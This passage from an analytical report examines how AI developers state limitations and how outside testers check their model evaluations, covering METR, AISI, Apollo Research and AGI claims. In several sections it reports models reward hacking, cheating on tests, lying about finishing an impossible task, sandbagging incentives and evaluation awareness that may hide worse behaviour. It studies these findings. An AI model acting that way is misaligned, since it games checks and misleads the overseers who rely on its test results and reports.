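Some of the others may not have needed to adjust anything. ter Riet and colleagues give two examples of a study departing from its plan. In one, staff take 2 per cent too long to refrigerate 29 blood samples out of 1,000. In the other, a trial drug contains a tenth of the intended active compound. The late samples hardly matter, but the weak drug could ruin the study, so readers need to know how big a problem is as well as that it exists.

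Industry-supported papers contained about 0.65 fewer acknowledged limitations on average than other papers, after the researchers allowed for differences such as journal, sample size and study quality. They also contained fewer hedging words, such as "may" and "suggest". The study does not show why, but the finding is relevant to what companies write about their own products.

While designing a tool to help people write about limitations, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022, *REAL ML*) interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers and six people from neighbouring fields, then asked four more researchers to try the tool and answer a survey. More than half of the 30 participants mentioned the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One said they kept to three or four limitations per paper, partly to avoid admitting too many to the reviewers. Several complained about page limits.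 Most participants had volunteered through social media, so they may care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

Developers of frontier models have no reviewers who can reject a system card, and a card of more than 200 pages has room to discuss limitations. But admitting a limitation may still hurt them with customers, investors and regulators. They can also fall into a habit that Smith and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about academic writing, call "the dismissal", in which writers mention a limitation only to play it down.

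### Four questions about a limitation

Smith and colleagues based part of their tool on a process from medicine. Authors state where a limitation arose, how it might affect the findings, what they could have done instead, and what they did to reduce its effect. Someone reading a model report mostly wants to know whether to believe a conclusion, and can ask four slightly different questions:

1. What did the developer not measure?
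2. In which direction may the result be wrong?
3. By how much?
4. What follows for the conclusion?

In the invented test of 50 failed experiments, the model answered 22 questions correctly without a search engine. If the developer discloses that the model had no search engine, readers know what the test left out, and if it adds that the model would probably do better with one, they also know that the score is probably too low. If a small trial then suggests that a search engine would add about four correct answers, the score would rise to about 26, close enough to the specialists' 30 that the developer should test again with a search engine or apply the stronger safeguards.

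Often nobody can tell how much a limitation affects the results. If a model successfully hides an ability, for example, its developer can't say how much it is hiding. The developer is then right to say it doesn't know, but it becomes more important to ask whether the limitation could change the conclusion. A sensible response is to apply the stronger safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills.

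### Anthropic's reasons for placing Opus 5.5 below CB-2

In its summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the company's biology and chemistry tests. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts.

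Anthropic states clearly what it concludes from these weaknesses, but readers will find it harder to judge how secure that conclusion is, because "several" could mean that Opus 5.5 did improve on other disqualifying weaknesses. If there were five and it had overcome two, readers would need to know whether any one of the remaining three was enough to keep it below the threshold. The summary doesn't name the weaknesses or explain how Anthropic weighs them.

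Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". If Opus 5.5 is much the same as Mythos 5.1, that uncertainty applies to it too, but the Opus 5.5 summary gives the verdict without the qualifier. A series of models, each only modestly better than the last, could also eventually cross the threshold without any single comparison looking alarming. To guard against that, Anthropic would have to compare each model with the threshold itself as well as with its predecessor.

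### Statements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At the start of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI lists these findings separately, but the second affects how to read the first. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and the new model recognises tests more often, then similar scores could hide worse behaviour in ordinary use. Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too strong, since greater awareness might not change behaviour. Readers would need an estimate of its effect to know.

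The card's biology section contains a more specific limitation. In the simulated laboratory test quoted by Turner, OpenAI assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility with several resources to support the model. An attacker with a poor laboratory might get less help from the model than the result suggests, so readers can infer one likely direction of error. OpenAI does not estimate the size of this error, and without a threshold for concerning results, it is unclear how even a precise estimate would affect the conclusion.

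Readers can also find limitations that OpenAI presents as part of its method. When two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats out of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialised knowledge might. The two found the model weak at this task. But the Critical level in biology concerns experts, who could ask better questions, so the result is less reassuring about that level than it first appears.

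Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", according to the change log. OpenAI also tells readers to consider the results alongside the failures that remain, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. The same update explains which alignment tests OpenAI built after training. This is useful because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. But anyone who read the card only at launch would have missed both additions.

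In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind explains why its estimates of harm from weapons misuse are highly uncertain, but does not say whether they are likely to be too high or too low.

The table applies the four questions to six statements, including a remark from Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5. The answers are based only on each statement's own wording. This is harsh, because a developer may answer a question elsewhere in a long report, but people often see such statements on their own. The six are only examples, and the one about Gemini is about a year older than the rest.

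| Statement | What the developer did not measure | Direction | Size | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 shares several of Mythos 5.1's disqualifying weaknesses | Not given; concerns the model, not the tests | Not given | Not given | The model is below CB-2 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness | Not given | Not given | "More" | Not given |
| OpenAI: the simulated laboratory was well resourced, and there is no threshold for concern | Work in an ordinary laboratory, by implication | Not given | Not given | Not given |
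| OpenAI: an absence of observed failures doesn't establish GPT-6 Astra's reliability | Behaviour in other settings | The model may look too reliable | Not given | Readers should weigh other findings too |
| Anthropic: alignment testing of Opus 5.5 "still has limits" | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Google DeepMind: estimates of harm from Gemini 3 Pro are highly uncertain | Missing historical and empirical data | Not given | "Highly uncertain" | Not given |

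No developer gives a figure for the possible error in any of the six, though sometimes a developer can get one by running another test. After GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI ran a follow-up test with newer flaws. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that testing. Contamination can't easily explain success with flaws that nobody had published, so OpenAI could set aside much of the original worry.

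A tester can also make a limitation useful to readers by explaining which claim a score supports. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores on biological knowledge. It explains that these scores, including about 61 per cent on a virology test, measure how well the model did on the questions it answered, not how much help the public can get with the safeguards on.

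### How a 72 per cent success rate lost its conditions

Even a well-explained limitation helps only the people who see it. In early 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could turn bugs in the Firefox web browser into working attacks. The test environment imitated Firefox 147 but left out some of its critical defences. The model fully succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts. Nearly all those successes relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed them from the test, the full success rate fell to 4.4 per cent.

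The podcaster Rob Wiblin repeated the headline figure in a commentary on Mythos, writing that Claude Opus 4.6 could turn a Firefox bug into a seriously harmful attack 1 per cent of the time and Mythos 72 per cent of the time. Someone who read only this comparison could easily think that Mythos would defeat an ordinary copy of Firefox in about three attempts out of four, which Anthropic had not tested.

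With all of Firefox's defences in place, the model would presumably succeed less often, but readers can't tell from the 72 per cent figure by how much. Without the two easiest bugs, the success rate was 4.4 per cent, about one-sixteenth as high. That isn't necessarily the true rate, because an attacker would look for the easiest bug available, and removing these two made the test harder than an attack in a month when similar bugs existed.

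If both models faced the same set-up, the figures support the claim that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at this test. They are weaker evidence about the danger to Firefox users. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model probably still stands despite the missing conditions, because the model had also exploited previously unknown flaws in real software. The missing conditions matter more to a reader who relies on the 72 per cent figure alone.

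In this case the missing caveat made the model look more dangerous as well as more capable. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes a similar risk with OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness "Medium", although its text had only marginally crossed from low risk to medium and its voice had stayed low. Samadi argues that the public may remember the category and forget the qualification. A developer can't control what others repeat, but it can put the main condition in the same sentence as the result and keep the wording short enough to quote whole, as in "72 per cent in a browser without some of its defences".

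A report's summary can also leave out caveats that appear in the body. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that external testing was consistent with its judgement that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. METR's caveat that it did not try to verify compliance with any threshold appears elsewhere in the card, even though Anthropic had the opportunity to edit the text. Both statements can be true, since evidence can be consistent with a claim without being a strong test of it. But someone who read only the summary would probably think METR gave a stronger endorsement than it did.

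### What limitations sections are good for

Outside researchers can use even an incomplete statement of limitations to decide where to look. Three of the four headings in the limitations section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describe ways the company may be underestimating how dangerous its models are. The models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, evaluation awareness may be more common, and some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how evaluation awareness changes its models' behaviour. Such an estimate would make the warning about evaluation awareness more useful.

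Publishing a judgement and its limits also lets others compare them with what the developer says later. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The company also downgraded its February verdict, and outsiders could see how far its position had moved only because it had published that verdict.

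Readers can ask developers to state too many limitations. One participant in the study by Smith and colleagues objected to warnings about things that researchers have not tested, because some health warnings lasted for decades before anyone checked them and found no risk. A report that listed every conceivable flaw would also make the important ones harder to find. Critics should also be careful not to punish developers for candour, because a company that publishes no limitations can't score badly on the four questions, even though it has told its readers less than Anthropic or OpenAI has.

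The CB-2 assessments show how a record can constrain a developer. Anthropic concluded that certain weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 from having CB-2 abilities, so it had to address those weaknesses again when it assessed Opus 5.5. If a later model overcomes them all, Anthropic will have to treat that model as having CB-2 abilities or explain what else still holds it back. Outsiders could hold Anthropic to this more easily if each card's summary named the weaknesses and gave the new model's result on each one.

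## Whether developers' test results hold up when others examine them

A developer can warn readers only about the problems it knows of. Outsiders who repeat a test, read the model's attempts or let it work for longer sometimes get a very different score. The two testers may have used different methods and described them accurately, but one may also have made a mistake, or run several tests and published the most convenient result. Selective reporting gives readers the most reason to distrust the tester's other claims, and it is usually the hardest of these explanations for outsiders to confirm.

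### Shortcuts in METR's tests

METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed to get a length for each task. The model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which it crosses 50 per cent.

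METR then looks for reward hacking. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR changes the scores where necessary before making its final estimate. For GPT-5.4, the initial scores gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. The reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, as OpenAI reports in its advice to evaluators.

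In a simplified example, a model succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours, so its time horizon is above eight hours. If reviewers find that 16 of those successes were shortcuts, only 44 remain, and the time horizon drops below eight hours, even if the model's results on shorter tasks haven't changed.

Both estimates for GPT-5.4 came from METR's own test, so METR wasn't correcting a claim by OpenAI. But a developer that skipped the human review could easily have published the higher figure in good faith.

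The review doesn't always produce a usable number. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
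|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its usual method of counting shortcuts as failures may be too harsh, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so decisions about a few tasks can change a high estimate substantially.

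METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which Sol's developer, OpenAI, had supplied.

OpenAI summarised METR's findings fairly in the GPT-5.6 card. It reported the unusual amount of cheating and METR's view that the measurement wasn't robust, and it linked to the full report. But it left out METR's three estimates, so someone who read only the card would not have learned how much the result depended on how cheating was treated.

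How often a model cheats also depends on the test. In hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of samples, slightly less than GPT-5.5 at 15 per cent. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding, because METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect the rate.

### Scores that rise with the token limit

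To keep costs down, testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, but this can make the model look weaker than it is. AISI tests hacking skills on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. OpenAI reports that in one such evaluation, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and that performance was still rising at the higher limit. The 59 per cent is presumably a relative gain, so a model that completed 10 steps of an attack at the lower limit would complete about 16 at the higher one.

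The score at 100 million tokens is a lower bound on what the model can do. If a test counts a task as solved once the model completes it, raising the token limit can only add successes. A model that fails at the limit may be unable to do the task, or it may have run out of tokens. If the score has stopped rising by that limit, more tokens probably wouldn't help much with that harness. If it is still rising, the limit probably caused at least some of the failures, but the tester doesn't know how many.

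The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, simulates a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen every model fail, and might have been reassured.

AISI and the security lab Irregular also studied narrower hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5 per cent with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If that gain of a little over 5 points per doubling continued, the model would score about 35 per cent with 100 million. AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60,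 which many attackers could afford.

A token limit can also determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had set its threshold at eight hours, the models would have exceeded it only with the higher limit.

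There can be good reasons for a low limit. AISI has also used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, because with more tokens the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon from its existing tasks. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, but it allows comparisons between them. Those comparisons still depend on the limit, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the past year, AISI found that hacking ability rose about 60 per cent more steeply with the higher limit.

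Extra tokens raise scores less in some fields than in others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token limits far above the usual ones. Scores kept rising beyond the usual limits on several tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But on HealthBench every model levelled off within the usual limit, so a low score there is less likely to result from too few tokens.

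The tokens were only part of the reason for the gains. McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers to each task, and in one version of the experiment they told the models whether each answer was right. This feedback is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for questions whose answers nobody can check quickly, so scores on those questions may overstate the help an ordinary user would get. McFadyen and colleagues also ran the tests without this feedback.

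A developer can easily tell readers when a token limit may have lowered a model's test result. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported that the model completed a 32-step attack in one of AISI's ten attempts. It also included AISI's observation that performance was still rising at the token limit, which suggests the model might do better with more tokens. The result is also uncertain because of chance, since one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

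### GPT-5.5's awareness of a sandbagging test

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it had a reason to. The tests gave the model information that high scores might lead its developers to remove an ability or block its release, so it had an incentive to score below 50 per cent. It answered 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly in one test, and it was the first OpenAI model that did not deliberately do badly on any of Apollo's tests of this kind.

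However, OpenAI also reports that 52 per cent of the samples in this test showed moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test. In some samples, the model named it as a test of sandbagging or deception. The figure was 0 per cent in the comparison condition, where the model had no incentive to do badly, so the incentive itself seems to have led the model to recognise the test.

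This makes the high score less reassuring. GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it doesn't sandbag, or because it recognised that it was being tested for sandbagging. The score alone doesn't show which, and only the first explanation gives much reason to expect the same honesty outside a test.

The result still has some value, because the model must also have done well on the other 48 per cent of samples, which showed no clear sign of awareness. Even if all its mistakes were in that group, it would have answered more than 99 per cent of those questions correctly, assuming samples of equal size. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so these samples can't rule out the second explanation.

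Apollo also gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Even if evaluation awareness may have improved some of the model's results, it did not make the model behave well on every test.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 16 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate may mean that Sol recognised fewer tests, or only that its awareness was harder to see. The earlier card gave an overall figure of 22.1 per cent for GPT-5.5, presumably from a different version or set of tests. A reader who compared Sol's 16 per cent with that figure would see a much smaller fall.

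The problem is less severe when signs of awareness are rare. In tests that did not prompt Sol to sabotage AI safety research, AISI found no confirmed case of it doing so, and only 3.2 per cent of samples showed awareness. This result is more reassuring than it would be if half the samples had shown awareness, but AISI still advised caution, partly because it had tested only a limited range of situations.

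### The o3 and Llama 4 scores from 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a test created by the research institute Epoch AI. On 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model, Epoch AI published its own result, which was about 10 per cent for the public version. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) presents the gap as a reason to scrutinise benchmarks closely.

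Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI may have used 180 problems, while Epoch used 290, and chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 7 points between sets of those sizes. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, or that the two sets of problems might have differed. OpenAI and Epoch also tested different versions of o3. According to BusinessGhana, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version, said that every public version used less computing power than the one it tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the public version for speed and real-world use.

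OpenAI's 25 per cent may well have been accurate for the system it tested. Its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), so the company had not hidden it. But the higher score got the attention, and customers could not buy the system that achieved it. The gap seems to have come from honest differences in method, which the choice of headline score made more misleading.

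Epoch's test was also not fully independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and owns them. Although most of the test was hidden from the public, OpenAI could see both the questions and the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. The gap doesn't suggest that OpenAI trained o3 on the questions, because that would probably have raised the public version's score too. Still, the 50 held-out questions would give a better check for contamination than the full set.

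The Llama 4 case is closer to selective reporting. Meta entered a variant of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard when it could have entered the version it was releasing. According to GizmoTechGuru, Meta admitted in April 2025 that it had promoted scores for a model that differed from the one available to developers. People use leaderboards to choose between models, so a high rank for a version they can't get is of little use to them.

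Testers now give more detail about versions and set-ups. Epoch labels its FrontierMath question sets by date and by whether they are public or private. In the notes it publishes with Epoch's scores, Our World in Data discloses OpenAI's funding and its access to some of the questions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, one with fewer safeguards, and a guide to setting up the harness. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to include at least one baseline test in Codex, its coding tool, because that is closer to how customers are likely to use its models.

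These practices don't prevent every mismatch. AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking but couldn't verify the final ones, because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

### How often organisations get different scores

For their Evaluation Cards project, Reuel and colleagues compared different organisations' scores on the same measure. In 51.9 per cent of the 181 groups of scores, the gap was more than 5 per cent. The figure covers disagreements between any organisations, including two outside testers, and doesn't show whose score was higher or which was right, so it doesn't measure how often developers' scores fail when outsiders check them. The 181 groups are also a small and probably unrepresentative part of the collection, since few results have a second score to compare them with.

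Some of the disagreements could be due to chance. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and two testers' results vary independently, their scores will differ by more than 5 points over 40 per cent of the time. With 1,000 questions, a gap that large would occur about 2 or 3 per cent of the time. A large gap on a long test is therefore more likely to have another cause, such as different prompts or settings, different grading, or a mistake.

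Reuel and colleagues also report that, among all pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from more than one party, only 7.2 per cent (about 65 of nearly 900) had a gap above the threshold. This figure seems to be much lower than the 51.9 per cent because it includes many pairs for which the parties had not reported the same measure, so their results could not be compared directly. The 51.9 per cent is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but neither figure measures how often a developer has misled anyone.

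### Telling a mistake from a choice

Changing the method does not always change the results much. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks and moved its tests to different software. METR (2026) then recalculated the time horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. METR could show this because it kept the earlier estimates and explained what had changed.

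Outside testers make errors too, so a gap between their score and a developer's doesn't by itself show that the developer was wrong. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, and it recorded the correction on its website.

Readers can sometimes spot a mistake without seeing any records. In the April 2026 version of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking did not meet its High threshold for speeding up AI research. Read literally, the passage gave no verdict on GPT-5.5, probably because OpenAI had reused it without changing the model's name. GPT-5.5 may well have fallen short too, since it scored 50.5 per cent on a test of finding bugs in research experiments, not significantly better than its predecessor.

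Selective reporting is harder to detect because every published number may be correct. Suppose the developer in the invented case of the 50 failed experiments writes five sets of 50 equally difficult questions, and the model's true success rate is 44 per cent on each. By chance, the highest of the five scores will average about 52 per cent and the lowest about 36. The developer could use the highest to advertise the model's skill, or the lowest to argue that the model is safely below a specialist's level. An outsider who repeated the test would probably get a score closer to 44 per cent, but without the developer's full test records couldn't tell whether the developer had been lucky or had chosen the result it liked.

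## Whether a developer's test for general intelligence can be independently assessed

Most claims in a model report concern one kind of ability, such as finding software flaws or troubleshooting an experiment. Occasionally a developer, or one of its executives, makes the much larger claim that a model has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means that it can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. No test covers that range, and people disagree about what counts as AGI, so whoever makes the claim has a lot of freedom in choosing the test and the pass mark. To assess the claim independently, an outsider needs five things:

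- a definition that the developer settled on before it saw the results
- tasks chosen by someone else, because a developer can pick the ones its model does well
- questions that the model hasn't met before
- scores from people who did the same tasks under similar conditions
- a description of the harness

### Microsoft's examples from GPT-4

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in March 2023, a team at Microsoft called OpenAI's new model GPT-4 an early but incomplete version of an AGI (Bubeck et al., 2023). Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. The team relied largely on tasks they had made up and tried on an early version of the model. In one, they asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code for a diagram, then deleted the horn from the code, and the model put it back. They chose unusual tasks like this to show that GPT-4 was doing more than repeating its training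 data.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data. As Marcus argued the next day in *The Sparks of AGI?*, outsiders therefore couldn't tell which tasks were new to the model, and the paper's central claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny". He added, crediting his colleague Ernie Davis, that OpenAI had begun to train its models on users' experiments, so a question that was new to the model when someone first asked it might be familiar to a later version.

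Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. But the statement gave no way to tell an early version of general intelligence from something else, and Marcus thought the claim was so vague that a calculator might count as an early and incomplete AGI. He also pointed out that the team acknowledged GPT-4's difficulty with planning complex tasks. Because they had called the model incomplete, this failure didn't count against their conclusion, and it is hard to think of a failure that would have.

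The team conceded in the paper that its approach was subjective and informal and might not meet scientific standards. But it considered the approach a useful first step. Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, told the New York Times he had started out very sceptical. Cade Metz reported in the same article, *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning* (2023), that outside experts couldn't verify the claims because the team had used a version without the later safety training. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful.

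Marcus was right about this claim, but outsiders can test some such claims even when the training data is secret. They can write new problems after the developer has finished training the model, keep them private, and replace them before they leak. In 2023 they would also have needed access to the version of the model that Microsoft had used.

### A world map in an untrained network

Some researchers have looked for signs of intelligence inside models instead. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark found that they could predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's internal activity when it read the place's name. Many people online took this as evidence that the model had learned a map of the world.

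In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) tried something similar on a small, untrained network with random weights. They fed it data about places in ten countries, including each place's coordinates mixed with random noise, and added many columns of pure noise. They then fitted a linear formula to the network's internal values. The formula could still roughly predict where places were, including places they had not used to fit it.

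The network had learned nothing, so finding a map inside a model doesn't show that the model understands geography. Altmeyer and colleagues got a comparable result, which nobody would take as a sign of AGI, with a standard statistical method for summarising data. When they applied it to the interest rates on US government bonds, its first two outputs closely followed the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates.

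The comparison with language models is imperfect because Altmeyer and colleagues gave their network the noisy coordinates directly, whereas a language model has to learn them from text. Their experiment also doesn't address the argument of Bubeck and colleagues, who judged GPT-4 by what it wrote. But it suggests a useful check, which is whether a much simpler system produces the same apparent sign of intelligence. If it does, the sign is little evidence of intelligence. Altmeyer and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems. Google DeepMind called it a milestone towards AGI, but much older logic programs could already prove geometry theorems.

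### Greg Brockman's claim about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that readers should decide for themselves whether the model was AGI, then added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the company wasn't officially calling the model AGI. But he closed the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and some reporters took this as the company's position. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Readers could easily think OpenAI had made a formal claim that it could be held to, but it had not.

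It is also unclear which definition of AGI Brockman had in mind, and each definition would require different evidence. Constantin writes that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's 2018 Charter has a more specific definition based on economically valuable work. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft also had a financial definition, according to press reports that Willison (2026) collects in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

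| Definition | Where it comes from | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's Charter | Comparisons with workers across a broad sample of jobs |
| Systems generally smarter than humans | Constantin's report of OpenAI's definition | Comparisons with people on many kinds of problem |
| Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | The 2023 agreement, as reported | Financial forecasts |

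Brockman seems to have had none of these firmly in mind. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the briefing that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be unfair to Brockman, who could sincerely believe that Astra has reached some important threshold, but outsiders can't test for AGI when it is described this vaguely.

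OpenAI's evidence at the launch consisted of demonstrations and benchmark scores. In a video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI also said the model could lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return. People are paid to do some of this work, so it is relevant to the Charter's definition. But OpenAI chose the examples, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how often the model fails.

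OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer software, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. That is good progress, but it compares Astra with another model, and the definition of general intelligence in OpenAI's Charter requires a comparison with people.

Some outside results were less impressive. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra hallucinated much less than its predecessor but did worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value. This doesn't refute Brockman, because a model can do worse than its predecessor and still outperform most workers. But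 it does show how much Astra's apparent ability depends on who picks the benchmarks.

Readers also had trouble establishing OpenAI's own figures, because the company changed five of them after publication. Emily Forlini of Fortune found the changes by comparing archived copies of the launch page. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. The FrontierMath score that OpenAI listed for Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 per cent to 78, then rose to 83. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run.

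Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought such changes were normal in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain each revision. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious. They found that OpenAI's system card didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic's models, so we can't conclude that OpenAI was simply improving its own position. But without the missing details, nobody outside the company could work out which of the two hallucination rates to believe.

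### The panel that was going to verify AGI

When OpenAI revised its partnership with Microsoft in October 2025, it announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (OpenAI, 2025).

A lot of money depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist, so both could benefit from a neutral judge.

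The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply. In February 2026 the two companies said only that the contractual definition and the process remained the same. If the definition was still the $100 billion in profits, the panel would have been judging OpenAI's earning power, and the public would have learned little about the model's intelligence from its approval.

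OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) says its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect, and Brockman told reporters in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract.

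The panel therefore seems to have lost its purpose, though it is unclear from the companies' announcements whether they formally abolished it or had ever appointed anyone to it. The amendment removed a financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI too early. It also let Brockman welcome reporters to the AGI era without needing an outside expert to agree.

### How ARC Prize checks a score

The best-known outside attempt to measure progress towards AGI comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI tests. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike Brockman, the foundation published its definition, tasks and scoring method well before the results he discussed.

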